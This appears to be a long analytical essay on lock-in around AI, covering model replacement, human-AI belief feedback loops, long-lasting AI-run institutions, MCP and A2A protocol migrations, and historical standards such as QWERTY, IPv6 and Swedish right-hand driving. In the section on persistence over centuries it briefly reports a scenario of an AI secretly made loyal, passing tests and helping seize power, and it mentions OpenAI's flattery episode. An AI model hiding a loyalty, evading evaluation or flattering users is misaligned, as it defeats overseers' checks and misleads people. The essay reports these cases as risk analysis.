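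This pressure changed later models. OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a more adjustable personality and options such as a "Friendly" style. Some of GPT-4o's manner therefore outlasted the model because customers asked for it, and no text or hidden signal was needed to pass it on. If firms came to rely on agents that split the difference, they could ask for later models to do the same. Advance notice, a choice of models, and a way to move saved instructions to another provider would give people time to adapt, though moving the instructions would also carry over the old habits.

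People may also get into the habit of not checking what AI produces. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to argue that this can be sensible for each person but bad for everyone. Suppose 100 colleagues use AI to write reports. Checking a report takes $5 worth of time and prevents $20 of later mistakes, a saving that all 100 share equally. Someone who checks alone spends $5 and gets back 20 cents, whereas if everyone checked, each would spend $5 and get back $20. But the colleagues face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma: each person saves money by not checking, whatever the others do, so nobody checks.

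A better model wouldn't solve the problem. If it made half as many mistakes, a person who checked alone would get back only 10 cents, although checking by everyone would still return $10 for every $5. Hila expects the habit of not checking to settle where people don't discuss their standards and have no institution to set them, and suggests discussion and such an institution as remedies. The argument is theoretical and not based on measurements. Hila also thinks the habit would be only locally stable, so a run of obvious errors might well get people checking again.

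### Beliefs that circulate between people and models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when people learn from an AI that has learned from them. One AI adviser and many people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and everyone makes their own imperfect measurements. The people tell the AI what they believe, it combines their views and announces the result, and they add the announcement to their own evidence. They mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer contains their own earlier opinions. As a result, they count the same evidence twice, then pass their updated beliefs back to the AI, which counts it again.

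The group fails to find the truth when

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

Here *N* − 1 is the number of people, *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and *λ*₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the AI takes in a tenth of each person's confidence, which adds up to ten times one person's confidence. Each person then takes in a tenth of that total, so the confidence returns to them at its original strength.

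With slightly less trust, the echo fades and new measurements bring the group to the truth. With slightly more trust, the echo grows exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements builds up only in proportion to time. If each round trip multiplies the echo by 1.1, it is about 117 times as strong after 50 trips. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer, and the errors in its early measurements largely determine which one.

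In these equations, wiping the AI's belief once does not clear the echo, because people still hold the belief and teach it back to the AI in the next round. Replacing the model would fail as a reset for the same reason. The echo would fade if people trusted the AI less or allowed for where its views came from. Qiu and colleagues add that fact-checking and abilities that a model gains without human data also work against lock-in. They also point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition for lock-in may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks.

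To see whether this could happen with opinions in ordinary language, they had 100 GPT-4.1 Nano agents play people and one more play an expert adviser. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four questions, including whether population decline would benefit future generations. The adviser read everyone's opinion and announced a combined view, and the agents then updated their own. In all eight runs, the groups moved to around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers told the agents how much to trust the adviser, and no new facts arrived from outside. Language models also often follow a majority, so the result may be weak evidence about people.

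Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models on a site that mirrored ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, though for one date this depended on the measure. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

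If that pattern is real, a new version narrowed the range of ideas further, when one might have expected it to widen the range again. But something else may have changed on those dates, and OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations. Less varied messages are also very different from a fixed false belief. The study gives some reason to look for a feedback loop using a company's own records, and researchers there could randomly assign which version people get.

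### Persistence over centuries

The patterns described so far could persist without anyone intending them to, but somebody powerful could also set out to preserve one. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "lock-in" for a feature of the world, typically a bad one, that stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. It traces the idea to work by the philosophers Nick Bostrom in 2005 and William MacAskill in 2025. In one of its examples, someone secretly makes a widely used AI system loyal to them. The system passes its tests because the loyalty shows only in certain situations, and that person later uses the system to seize power and suppress dissent.

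In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest case that such a state could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Human institutions drift because their members die and successors understand the founders' aims differently, whereas an AI system is a digital file that people can copy exactly.

Copying can preserve data over very long periods because errors in separate copies rarely coincide. Suppose each bit in a file of a trillion bits has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about a million errors in the first year. If a machine kept three copies and corrected them every year by majority vote, about three errors a year would remain. With five copies, it would be about one every 100,000 years, and with seven, about one every 29 billion years.

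An institution could use this to preserve its goals as well as its records. It could keep the original AI, consult it about cases the founders had not foreseen, and test every new system against it. AI officials, police and soldiers with the institution's goals would not retire or change sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps far longer, if it also had no rival strong enough to overthrow it. They argue that this is feasible, not that it will happen. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes other ways that events in the near future could have permanent effects, such as rulers no longer dying of old age and the settlement of space.

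One objection is that exact copying prevents accidental changes but doesn't stop people from making deliberate ones. Even if OpenAI had kept a perfect copy of GPT-4o, the model would still have disappeared from ChatGPT when the company chose to remove it. The people in charge of a lasting institution could change their minds or fall out, unless they had given up the power to alter it. The plan also requires developers to give an AI exactly the goals they intend, and in April 2025 OpenAI failed to foresee that rewarding responses users gave a thumbs-up would encourage flattery. Even a perfect copy of the original AI might judge badly in a world it had never seen, or rule differently depending on how a question was worded.

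Small risks also add up. An institution with a 0.1% chance of collapse each year has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. Supporters of the argument can reply that the risk would not stay constant, because an institution that had defeated its rivals and spread its copies widely would face less risk each century. That may be true, but only if the institution survives the dangerous early period and no new kind of threat appears later.

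Today's conventions among agents are weak evidence about whether behaviour can be preserved when models are replaced. If a haggling habit disappears with the next model, it is because a company was free to replace the model and nobody powerful wanted to keep the habit. A ruler who controlled the replacements could choose to keep it. If the habit lasts ten years, it is probably because old training text contains it and nobody cares enough to change it, which wouldn't stop a determined opponent. A better test would be to give a model a goal, then have one team try to preserve it through repeated retraining while another tries to remove it.

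## How agent protocols become hard to change

A company can replace the model behind its agents without asking anyone, but if it changes its side of a protocol, it can lose contact with everyone who hasn't made the same change. Lock-in therefore seems most likely at the protocol layer. This layer is also the easiest to study, because protocol maintainers publish every change and outsiders can test which version a server supports.

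### What the two main protocols do

Suppose an agent needs to search a company's documents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The program running the agent requests a list of tools from the company's server. The server returns the name and description of each tool, including one named "search_docs". The model picks that tool and writes a query. The program sends the server a short structured message with the tool's name and the query, as in the worked example in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. The server runs the search, and the program passes the results to the model.

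With Agent2Agent (A2A), an agent that offers a service to other agents, including those of other companies, publishes an "agent card" at a standard web address. The card lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, one agent sends another a request for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The second agent opens a task with a status such as submitted, working or completed. The first agent can check the status or cancel the task, and it receives the route without needing to know how the second agent found it.

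Before A2A, developers had to write new code for each pairing of agents built on different systems, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Connecting ten systems this way means writing code for 45 pairs. With a shared protocol, each system needs only one connection, and each new system that joins makes the protocol more useful to the others. This is the kind of network effect that decides the winner in Arthur's market.

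### From two companies to a foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts widely used open-source software. According to Anthropic, the donation left MCP's governance unchanged, so its maintainers still decide what goes into the specification. A2A joined the foundation in August 2026, with more than 150 organisations backing it. By 22 October the foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), including the Royal Bank of Canada and the US standards agency NIST.

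Developers usually build on MCP with official software kits. These kits had over 400 million monthly downloads in July 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Total downloads had passed 5 billion by late November, with more than 4.5 billion of them in the previous year, according to Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026).

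Download counts overstate use, because automated systems often fetch the same software kit again when they rebuild a program. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) mentions a consultant who audited a client's server and found 61 tool calls in three months, 58 of them from the client's own engineers. Losing a server like that would matter little to anyone, so the number of installations also overstates how disruptive a change would be.

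Some parts of the system are still unsettled. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several other agent protocols, including one that Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched in summer 2026 for finding services. Whoever controls how agents find services can influence which ones they find. A regulator worried about fair competition may therefore have more room to act on protocols for finding services than on those for tool calls, where MCP is already the industry standard.

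### A rebuild after twenty months

On 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers released the largest revision since its launch. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that they originally designed the protocol for a desktop application connected to a program on the same computer. Each connection began with a handshake, where the two programs exchanged their versions and capabilities. A web server could then open a session, whose ID the client had to repeat in every later message.

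Sessions caused trouble for large services, which run on many interchangeable machines. The machine that received a client's second message might have no record of the first. Operators had to route each client's messages to the same machine or have all the machines share their records.

The revision removed the handshake and sessions. Each message now carries its own version and capabilities, so any machine can handle it. Caitie McCaffrey, an MCP maintainer at Microsoft, told Arcade that 40–50% of the protocol messages across Microsoft's servers had been overhead, and that about 90% of uses didn't need sessions. The change took 13 months from June 2025, when the maintainers began debating it.

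The maintainers also tightened authorisation. According to the final Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), a client must now check which login service issued a permission code, if the response names one, and must not reuse its credentials with a different service. This makes it harder for one login service to impersonate another. The maintainers also marked three core features for removal: Roots, which tells a server which folders to work in; Sampling, which lets a server use the client's model; and Logging.

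The rebuild is good evidence that MCP was not locked in after 20 months. The maintainers replaced the way every connection begins, despite hundreds of millions of monthly downloads.

But the same revision made later removals slower. In March 2025 the maintainers had added a feature for sending messages in batches, and in June they dropped it without a notice period. Under the new Model Context Protocol deprecation policy, a feature must stay in the specification for at least 12 months after a release marks it as deprecated, meaning due for removal. The maintainers removed the handshake at once, but this policy would have required them to keep it for at least another year.

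The notice period for Roots, Sampling and Logging ends on 28 July 2027. MCP will now have two releases a year, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), so the first one that could drop these features is due on 28 September 2027. Someone who objected to another feature in December 2026 would face a longer wait:

1. The maintainers would have to approve a proposal by mid-January 2027 to include it in the release of 30 March.
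2. The 12 months would then run until 30 March 2028.
3. The spring 2028 release, on the last Tuesday of March, would come two days too early, so the feature would stay until September 2028.

The maintainers could presumably move a release by two days. They can also cut the notice period to 90 days for a known security flaw that has no other fix.

A notice period delays the removal of a feature, but it can also make removal easier. MCP's design principles had described removing anything from the specification as "nearly impossible", and large companies had complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt". The policy gives those companies a date after which the maintainers may drop a feature. Still, the maintainers don't plan many more changes as deep as this one. According to a report from the Agentic AI Foundation, they aimed to settle how messages travel and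 then rarely revisit it.

### Servers that stayed on the old version

Large providers announced support for the new MCP within days, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. Most of the servers in MCP's public registry moved much more slowly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, drew 1,000 listed servers at random and sent each a new-style and an old-style request, first on 24 October and again on 24 November:

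| What the server supported | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 499 | 400 |
| Both versions | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Unknown, login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unknown, no connection or another response | 82 | 176 |

Among servers whose version was visible, the share supporting only the old version fell from 79.7% to 72.9%, partly because old servers went offline. Of the 422 old-only servers visible on both dates, 27 had added the new version by November, 16 of them on a single domain. Some of the 27 may have supported it already, because in October they refused a new-style request sent without a login.

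At that rate, half of the old-only servers would still be old-only after about ten months. Excluding the one large domain, reaching that point would take about two years. These figures are rough, since two dates are too few to establish a trend.

New servers also added to the backlog, which was still growing three months after the replacement came out. Most of the sampled servers first appeared in the registry after late August, about a month after the revision. At most 419 had appeared earlier, so at least 80 of the 499 old-only servers appeared after late August.

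None of the servers that supported both versions in October had switched to only the new one by November. Their operators have little reason to drop the old version while some clients need it. Client developers, in turn, have to keep the old handshake, as Wang and colleagues recommend, because most visible servers still require it. The advice is sensible for each developer, but following it removes much of the pressure on server operators to change.

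The study counted servers rather than traffic, and the busiest servers may well have switched to the new version first. GitHub, for example, had already handled more than 100,000 requests on that version when one of its engineers spoke to Arcade.

A2A's version 1.0, released in March 2026, caused a similar problem. It changed the status "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING" and removed a label that programs used to tell kinds of content apart. A program written for the earlier version won't recognise the new status unless someone updates it or adds a translator. A company with some agents on version 0.3 and others on 1.0 therefore has to check both ends of every connection.

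A2A's software kits include a compatibility mode for the older version of the protocol, but the kits weren't all released at the same time. The JavaScript kit reached 1.0 four months after the maintainers had finalised the specification. A firm whose agents used several programming languages would have had to run both versions of the protocol in the meantime.

### What software can translate

Differences in format are easy to fix because both versions of a message contain the same information. Translation software can replace "working" with "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and nobody else has to change anything. MCP's Ruby software development kit supports old and new clients side by side, and one of its components lets code written in the new style serve older clients unchanged.

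Gateways, programs that sit between agents and servers and direct the traffic, make change easier still. MCP's new web messages put the tool's name in a header, which network software can read without opening the rest of the message. A company can therefore set limits for one tool at the gateway without changing every server behind it. It can also run the old and new versions on separate routes and move its features across gradually.

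Extensions let some users adopt a new feature without waiting for everyone. In a draft extension for sending files, a server offers its file tool only to clients that support the extension, and gives others an alternative or leaves the tool out. But the company that runs a gateway may itself become hard to replace. The consultant quoted by InfoQ thought money was already flowing to gateways and registries instead of to servers.

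Identity and permission are harder to add later, because a translator can't supply information that nobody recorded. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent hires a freight agent, which hires a third agent to compare prices. The third agent logs in to a price database with a valid password. If the messages don't record which firm started the chain or how much it allowed the agents to spend, no translator can work that out afterwards. The developers of all three agents would have to change them to pass the information along, and the database's owner would have to decide which agents to trust with what.

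Authorisation features can be added to a protocol after launch, as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows, but the process is slow. In the nine months after MCP's launch, contributors added OAuth, a common standard for granting access, according to GitHub. The July 2026 revision tightened the rules, but servers that support only the old version don't follow the new ones. According to the MCP roadmap of August 2026, authorisation is still designed for a person approving access in a browser. The maintainers now want a standard way for an agent to act for someone who isn't there, or to pass on part of its authority to another agent.

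Record-keeping is the hardest thing to make up for later, because developers who start keeping logs in 2028 can't recover what agents did in 2026. Even a careful log may be incomplete, because the tools on MCP servers are too easy to change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that half of the MCP servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised to agents, two in five silently. The registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions, so a log showing that an agent used "search" in March may not show what "search" did then.

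*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared MCP, A2A and three other protocols against a list of functions that groups of agents would need in order to make decisions under supervision. None provided every function on the list, which includes passing a decision to a human and keeping a record that someone can replay. All five lacked voting and a way to record dissent. Kang and Diponegoro conclude that these functions belong in a separate layer above the protocols. If so, developers could add some of them later, probably including voting, without another rebuild. But a reliable audit needs the underlying protocols to pass on who asked for what.

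A breaking revision is a good time to add such requirements, because developers have to change their software anyway. In *Governance as Infrastructure*, Nwodo and Garg (2026) urge companies to treat the July migration as a matter of permissions and audit as well as of how messages travel. A policymaker who wanted MCP to record which firm was behind each request would have met less resistance in early 2026 than a year after everyone had migrated. There may be more breaking revisions, but probably fewer if the maintainers succeed in keeping the protocol's foundations unchanged.

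### Whether AI makes changing cheap

A possible objection is that AI can now rewrite the code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes converting Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude converted it in 11 days.

GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line, not counting wages.

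These cases show that rewriting code has become much cheaper, which weakens one source of lock-in. But in each case a single organisation controlled the program and could decide to replace it, whereas changing a protocol also depends on whether its other users adopt the change.

Suppose a supplier earns $10,000 a month through an old protocol, and would earn $12,000 if it and all its customers moved to a new one. If rewriting its software costs $100,000, the supplier needs 50 months to recover that cost, even if everyone moves together. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, it needs only one month. But if the supplier moves alone, it still loses $10,000 a month until its customers follow.

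The supplier can avoid that loss by supporting both protocols, and AI makes this cheaper too. This is probably the best argument that AI weakens lock-in, because nobody has to wait for others before adopting something new. Supporting both works well for a more convenient format but much less well for a safety rule. If a new version checks who an agent is working for, an agent can avoid the check by using the old version for as long as the server accepts it. The rule protects a server only once its operator turns off the old version, which still cuts off any customers who haven't switched.

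The MCP migration also suggests that the work of rewriting code is often not the main obstacle. GitHub's migration consisted mostly of deleting code, and the maintainers had published new kits on the day of the release. Yet few of the listed servers moved between October and November. Many may have had no one looking after them, and so no one to start the rewrite. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 8,401 MCP projects, classed over half as low-value or abandoned.

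AI coding agents could slow a migration to a new protocol version. Many developers now have these agents write MCP software using the official development kits. The agents' models learned from code that mostly used the old version, and may keep using that version unless told otherwise. This might help explain why new servers still appear that support only the old version, though nobody seems to have tested it.

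### How to tell whether a protocol is hardening

Four measures would show whether these protocols are becoming harder to change. Most already have a baseline:

| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incompatible changes | A major one in A2A in March 2026 and in MCP in July 2026 |
| Notice before removal | At least 12 months for MCP features, with no formal minimum before July 2026 |
| Implementations | Six official software kits for A2A, and six in the top tier of MCP's official kits |
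| Use of old versions | 72.9% of MCP servers with a visible version supported only the old one; share of traffic unknown |

Incompatible changes might become rarer simply because the design is good enough to leave alone. An observer could therefore also count how often maintainers reject an improvement because it would break existing software. A rise in that number would be a clearer sign that the protocol is becoming hard to change.

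The number of implementations should also be interpreted carefully, because official kits come from the same project and are weaker evidence of independence than software that other teams have written from the specification. More independent implementations would make a protocol less dependent on any one company, but changing it would then require persuading more teams and updating more code.

The share of traffic on old versions would be the most useful figure, because it would show how much activity removing those versions would interrupt. MCP's maintainers have no shared way of measuring use. Operators of large gateways could count requests by version and publish the totals without revealing message contents.

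A notice period has less effect if nothing happens when it ends. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim, which found that most developers of applications built on hosted language models switched to a new model only after the old one's retirement date. MCP's maintainers have yet to enforce such a date. The Model Context Protocol register of deprecated features (2026) lists none that they have removed under the new policy. The first test will probably be HTTP+SSE, an older way of sending MCP messages over the web that the project has discouraged since March 2025. The policy gave it only three more months, so the maintainers could drop it in the release of 30 March 2027.

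## How long past standards and platforms stayed open to change

MCP is only two years old, too young to show how long a protocol stays open to change. Older standards and platforms have longer records:

| Case | When it spread | When people recognised the fault | When and how it changed | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | 1873 to the mid-1890s | Critics by 1893, a well-known rival in the 1930s | It hasn't | Over 100 hours of retraining per typist, in one test |
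| IPv4 internet addresses | From 1983 | Early 1990s | Network by network since the late 1990s, about half complete | No reliable total |
| Email without sender checks | 1980s | 1990s | Optional checks from the mid-2000s, which large providers began to require in 2024 | No reliable total |
| Railway gauge in the American South | From the 1830s | By the 1850s | All at once, 31 May to 1 June 1886 | At least $1.2 million |
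| Driving on the left in Sweden | 18th century | First bill to change it in the 1920s | All at once, 3 September 1967 | Over 600 million kronor ($120 million) |
| Myspace | 2003 to 2007 | About 2007 | Users moved to Facebook, which led worldwide by 2008 | Little for users, about $545 million for the owner |

Two of these standards changed within days, but only after people had complained about them for decades.

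### QWERTY and the keyboard that may not have been better

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes began developing his typewriter in 1867. Its metal type bars tended to jam when the typist hit keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys to make this rarer. Remington began producing the machine in 1873, but it sold badly, and in 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon offered other layouts on machines without this fault. One of them, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

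In David's account, touch typing established QWERTY as the standard keyboard layout. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. A typist who learned QWERTY could work in more offices, and an office with QWERTY machines had more typists to choose from. Manufacturers could change a machine's keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily relearn them, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too. The choice of layout therefore stayed open for about 20 years after the first sales, but for less than ten years after touch typing appeared.

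David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard layout. The main evidence was a 1940s US Navy experiment with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The Navy reported that faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior, and the pair restated their case in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996). In a Navy study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard raised their average speed by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute, while 18 others given extra training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final speed. Liebowitz and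 Margolis calculated that the higher starting speed alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and by one account ran this one.

The US government commissioned a more careful test, which Earle Strong published in 1956. Ten typists needed over 100 hours of training on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten typists who were getting more practice on QWERTY. The test was small, and it addressed whether an office should retrain experienced staff, not which layout a beginner should learn. Still, if Dvorak's layout has an advantage, it is probably far smaller than the Navy reported.

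QWERTY's origin also looks less accidental than it once did. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, reported evidence that strongly supported David's arguments. But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that the layout was a near-optimal design for the early typewriter, because Sholes gave neighbouring type bars letters that rarely occur together in English. According to a count they cite, typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* (about 145,000 words) would have used neighbouring bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

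Galbraith and Kay also doubt that QWERTY's survival is a case of path dependence, since anyone can now rearrange a computer's keys and almost nobody does. This is harder to accept, because phones still use a layout that Sholes arranged around typebars, which disappeared long ago. QWERTY is still an example of a standard that outlasted its original purpose, though with little proven harm. That is close to what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence, the harmless kind.

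The example also shows that switching can cause continuing inconvenience. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) argues that the main obstacle to using a Dvorak keyboard is having to change the settings on every borrowed computer for as long as everyone else uses QWERTY, rather than learning the new layout once. If so, a one-off subsidy for retraining would not have been enough to bring about a switch.

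### Changes that help only once others make them

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address, and version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) has room for about 4.3 billion. Engineers saw in the early 1990s that these would run out, and published a replacement, IPv6, in 1995. On 28 March 2026, 50.1% of Google's users reached it over IPv6, according to *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026). The share was 73% in France and 10% in Spain. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, gives a lower worldwide figure of 42% in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), weighting each country by its number of internet users.

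IPv4 and IPv6 can't communicate directly, which explains much of the delay. Suppose an online shop has 10,000 visitors, half of whom can use IPv6. All 10,000 can already reach the shop over IPv4, since people with IPv6 have kept some way of reaching older sites. If the shop adds IPv6, it pays for the work and gains no visitors. If it then turns off IPv4 to save money, it loses the 5,000 who can't use IPv6. Even if 95% of people could use IPv6, it would lose 500. The saving comes only at the end, so every shop has a reason to let others go first. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* points out that this is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing alone.

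This problem doesn't arise when a change benefits whoever makes it, as IPv6 did for some networks. Older internet providers had already spent heavily on IPv4 and wanted a return on that investment. Newer ones had less invested in IPv4, and APNIC says that IPv6 can lower their total costs. It gives the example of the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio, and India's IPv6 share is now 72%. Elsewhere, address translation made the shortage bearable by letting many devices share one IPv4 address. This workaround adds complexity, but each provider could adopt it without waiting for others.

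A commenter on APNIC's article estimated growth since 2018 at about ten percentage points every three years. At that rate, Google's figure would reach 90% around 2038.

The internet's forerunner, ARPANET, had changed protocols much faster. It moved to IPv4 on 1 January 1983, a deadline set by the US Defense Department. The network had only a few hundred computers, and the department could cut off any that weren't ready.

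Email had a different fault. Under the standard of 1982, the computer that delivers a message states who sent it, and the receiving computer has no way to check. Anyone could therefore send mail in a bank's name. By the late 1990s forged mail was a common nuisance. Engineers left the delivery standard alone and added optional checks on top of it:

- With SPF, from the mid-2000s, the owner of a domain such as a bank's publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
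- With DKIM, from 2007, the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiver can verify.
- With DMARC, from 2012, the owner tells receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks, such as rejecting it.

These checks had the same problem as IPv6. A bank's list protected nobody until receivers consulted it, and a receiver that rejected all unlisted mail in 2006 would have lost many genuine messages. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo, which run a large share of the world's inboxes, began requiring all three checks from bulk senders. Google set the threshold at about 5,000 messages a day. Those senders then had their own reason to comply, because their mail might not arrive otherwise.

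The repair is still incomplete. A forwarded message can fail the SPF check because the forwarding server isn't on the list, and a fraudster who registers a lookalike domain can pass all three checks. Even so, email is probably the most encouraging precedent for adding proof of identity to agent protocols after they have spread. But the repair took about 40 years and needed two companies large enough to insist on it.

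### Two standards that changed overnight

Most railways in the American South ran on track five feet wide, three and a half inches wider than the standard in the rest of the country. In the 1850s, moving freight between trains delayed it by a full day at each boundary. Later, steam hoists lifted each car onto a different set of wheels, which was quicker but still expensive. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, after weeks of preparation, teams of workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track, leaving a half-inch difference that trains could tolerate (Gross 2019, *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*).

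A railway that converted alone would have gained little or nothing. If three southern lines ran in a row from the border with the northern network, freight cars bound for the third line would change wheels once, at the border. If only the first line converted, they would change wheels at its southern end instead. If only the middle line converted, they would change wheels three times, at the border and at both ends of the middle line. They would avoid changing wheels only if all three lines converted.

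The southern railways could act together because they already ran a cartel to keep freight prices up. Its members owned most of the region's track. They decided on the conversion in July 1885 and committed to a plan in February 1886. Gross estimates that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in 2019 money. Based on what breaks in gauge had been costing one railway, its spending on the conversion would have paid for itself in about 19 months.

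Service became faster, but the cartel didn't lower its prices. On shorter routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40% to 56% at the expense of steamships, but total shipments didn't measurably grow. Gross argues that the cartel gave the railways a way to coordinate and high enough prices to recover the cost, and that without it the change might not have happened at that time or on that scale. Congress outlawed such cartels four years after the change.

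Sweden had a similar problem at its borders, because it drove on the left and its neighbours drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament nevertheless voted in 1963, by almost six to one, to switch. Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, gives estimates of the cost at four dates:

| Year | Estimated cost of switching |
|---|---|
| 1943 | 16 million kronor |
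| 1946 | 27 million kronor |
| 1959 | 215 million kronor |
| 1967 | Over 600 million kronor |

These figures are unusually direct evidence that a standard gets harder to change over time, because they show the cost of the same change at different dates. The cost doubled roughly every four and a half years. Some of the increase was inflation, and much of the rest probably came from the growth of motoring, which meant more buses, signs and junctions to convert.

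Over the same period, however, switching became more valuable. In 1955, 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish border, and officials expected at least 15 million in 1970. Delays at the edge of the southern rail network had also grown with trade. A standard can therefore become more likely to change even as changing it gets more expensive, if keeping it also causes more problems. People who warn about hardening tend to consider only the rising cost of change.

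The Swedish government paid for almost all of the switch to driving on the right through a special vehicle tax that ran from 1964 to 1967. A six-member commission planned the change, and more than three years' notice helped limit the expense. Sweden had 4,020 new buses by the day of the switch, but more than half replaced buses that were due for retirement anyway. Only about 1,000 buses left service early. Workers put up new signs in advance and covered them. Most of the country stopped traffic for five hours on the morning of Sunday 3 September 1967.

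The commission decided against letting drivers practise. In simulations, drivers who tried driving on the right and then returned to the left made more mistakes than those who had never tried it. The pilot schemes that Tomašev and colleagues recommend for agent markets would have been dangerous here.

According to Popular Science, road deaths in Sweden fell from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967, the year the country switched to driving on the right. Lower speed limits probably helped, and deaths later gradually rose again. Within two months of the switch, 57% of Swedes approved of it and 20% opposed it.

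The cartel and the commission each set a date for everyone to switch, so nobody had to go first. Each could also cover the one-off cost, the cartel through freight prices and the commission through a temporary tax. IPv6 has had no final date and no coordinator with that kind of power. It also needed them less, because two internet protocols can run side by side, while two driving rules on one road would kill people. Running both protocols made the change to IPv6 safer but much slower.

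### How Myspace lost its lead

Myspace lost its lead to Facebook within a few years, even though strong network effects should make social networks good candidates for lock-in. Myspace was the leading social network in the mid-2000s, and the media company News Corp bought it for $580 million. In September 2007 it had 58.6 million visitors, 24% more than a year earlier (Fortt, 2007, *MySpace still top dog, but Facebook gaining fast*). By mid-2008 Facebook was ahead worldwide, with 123.9 million monthly visitors to Myspace's 114.6 million (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook edges its way past MySpace*). Facebook took the lead in the United States in May 2009, by 70.29 million to 70.24 million (Corbin, 2009, *Facebook Surges Past MySpace in U.S.*). News Corp sold Myspace in 2011 for a reported $35 million (The New Republic, *Myspace and the Curse of Success*).

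Myspace went from healthy growth to second place among US social networks in 20 months, and its 2007 visitor numbers showed little sign of this. *Hot today, gone tomorrow* (Torkjazi, Rejaie and Willinger, 2009) studied over 360,000 Myspace profiles and suggested that people drift away from a network, usually without warning, when its owner stops innovating.

Leaving Myspace took very little effort. Facebook was free, and people didn't have to close their old account to join. Online Fandom's *Social network sites* (2007) noted that many people were active on several networks at once. People also mostly care whether their own friends are on a network, so thirty classmates could move together without waiting for millions of strangers. According to an article in the Deccan Herald, network effects don't necessarily tip a market towards one winner unless users also see switching as difficult or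 expensive.

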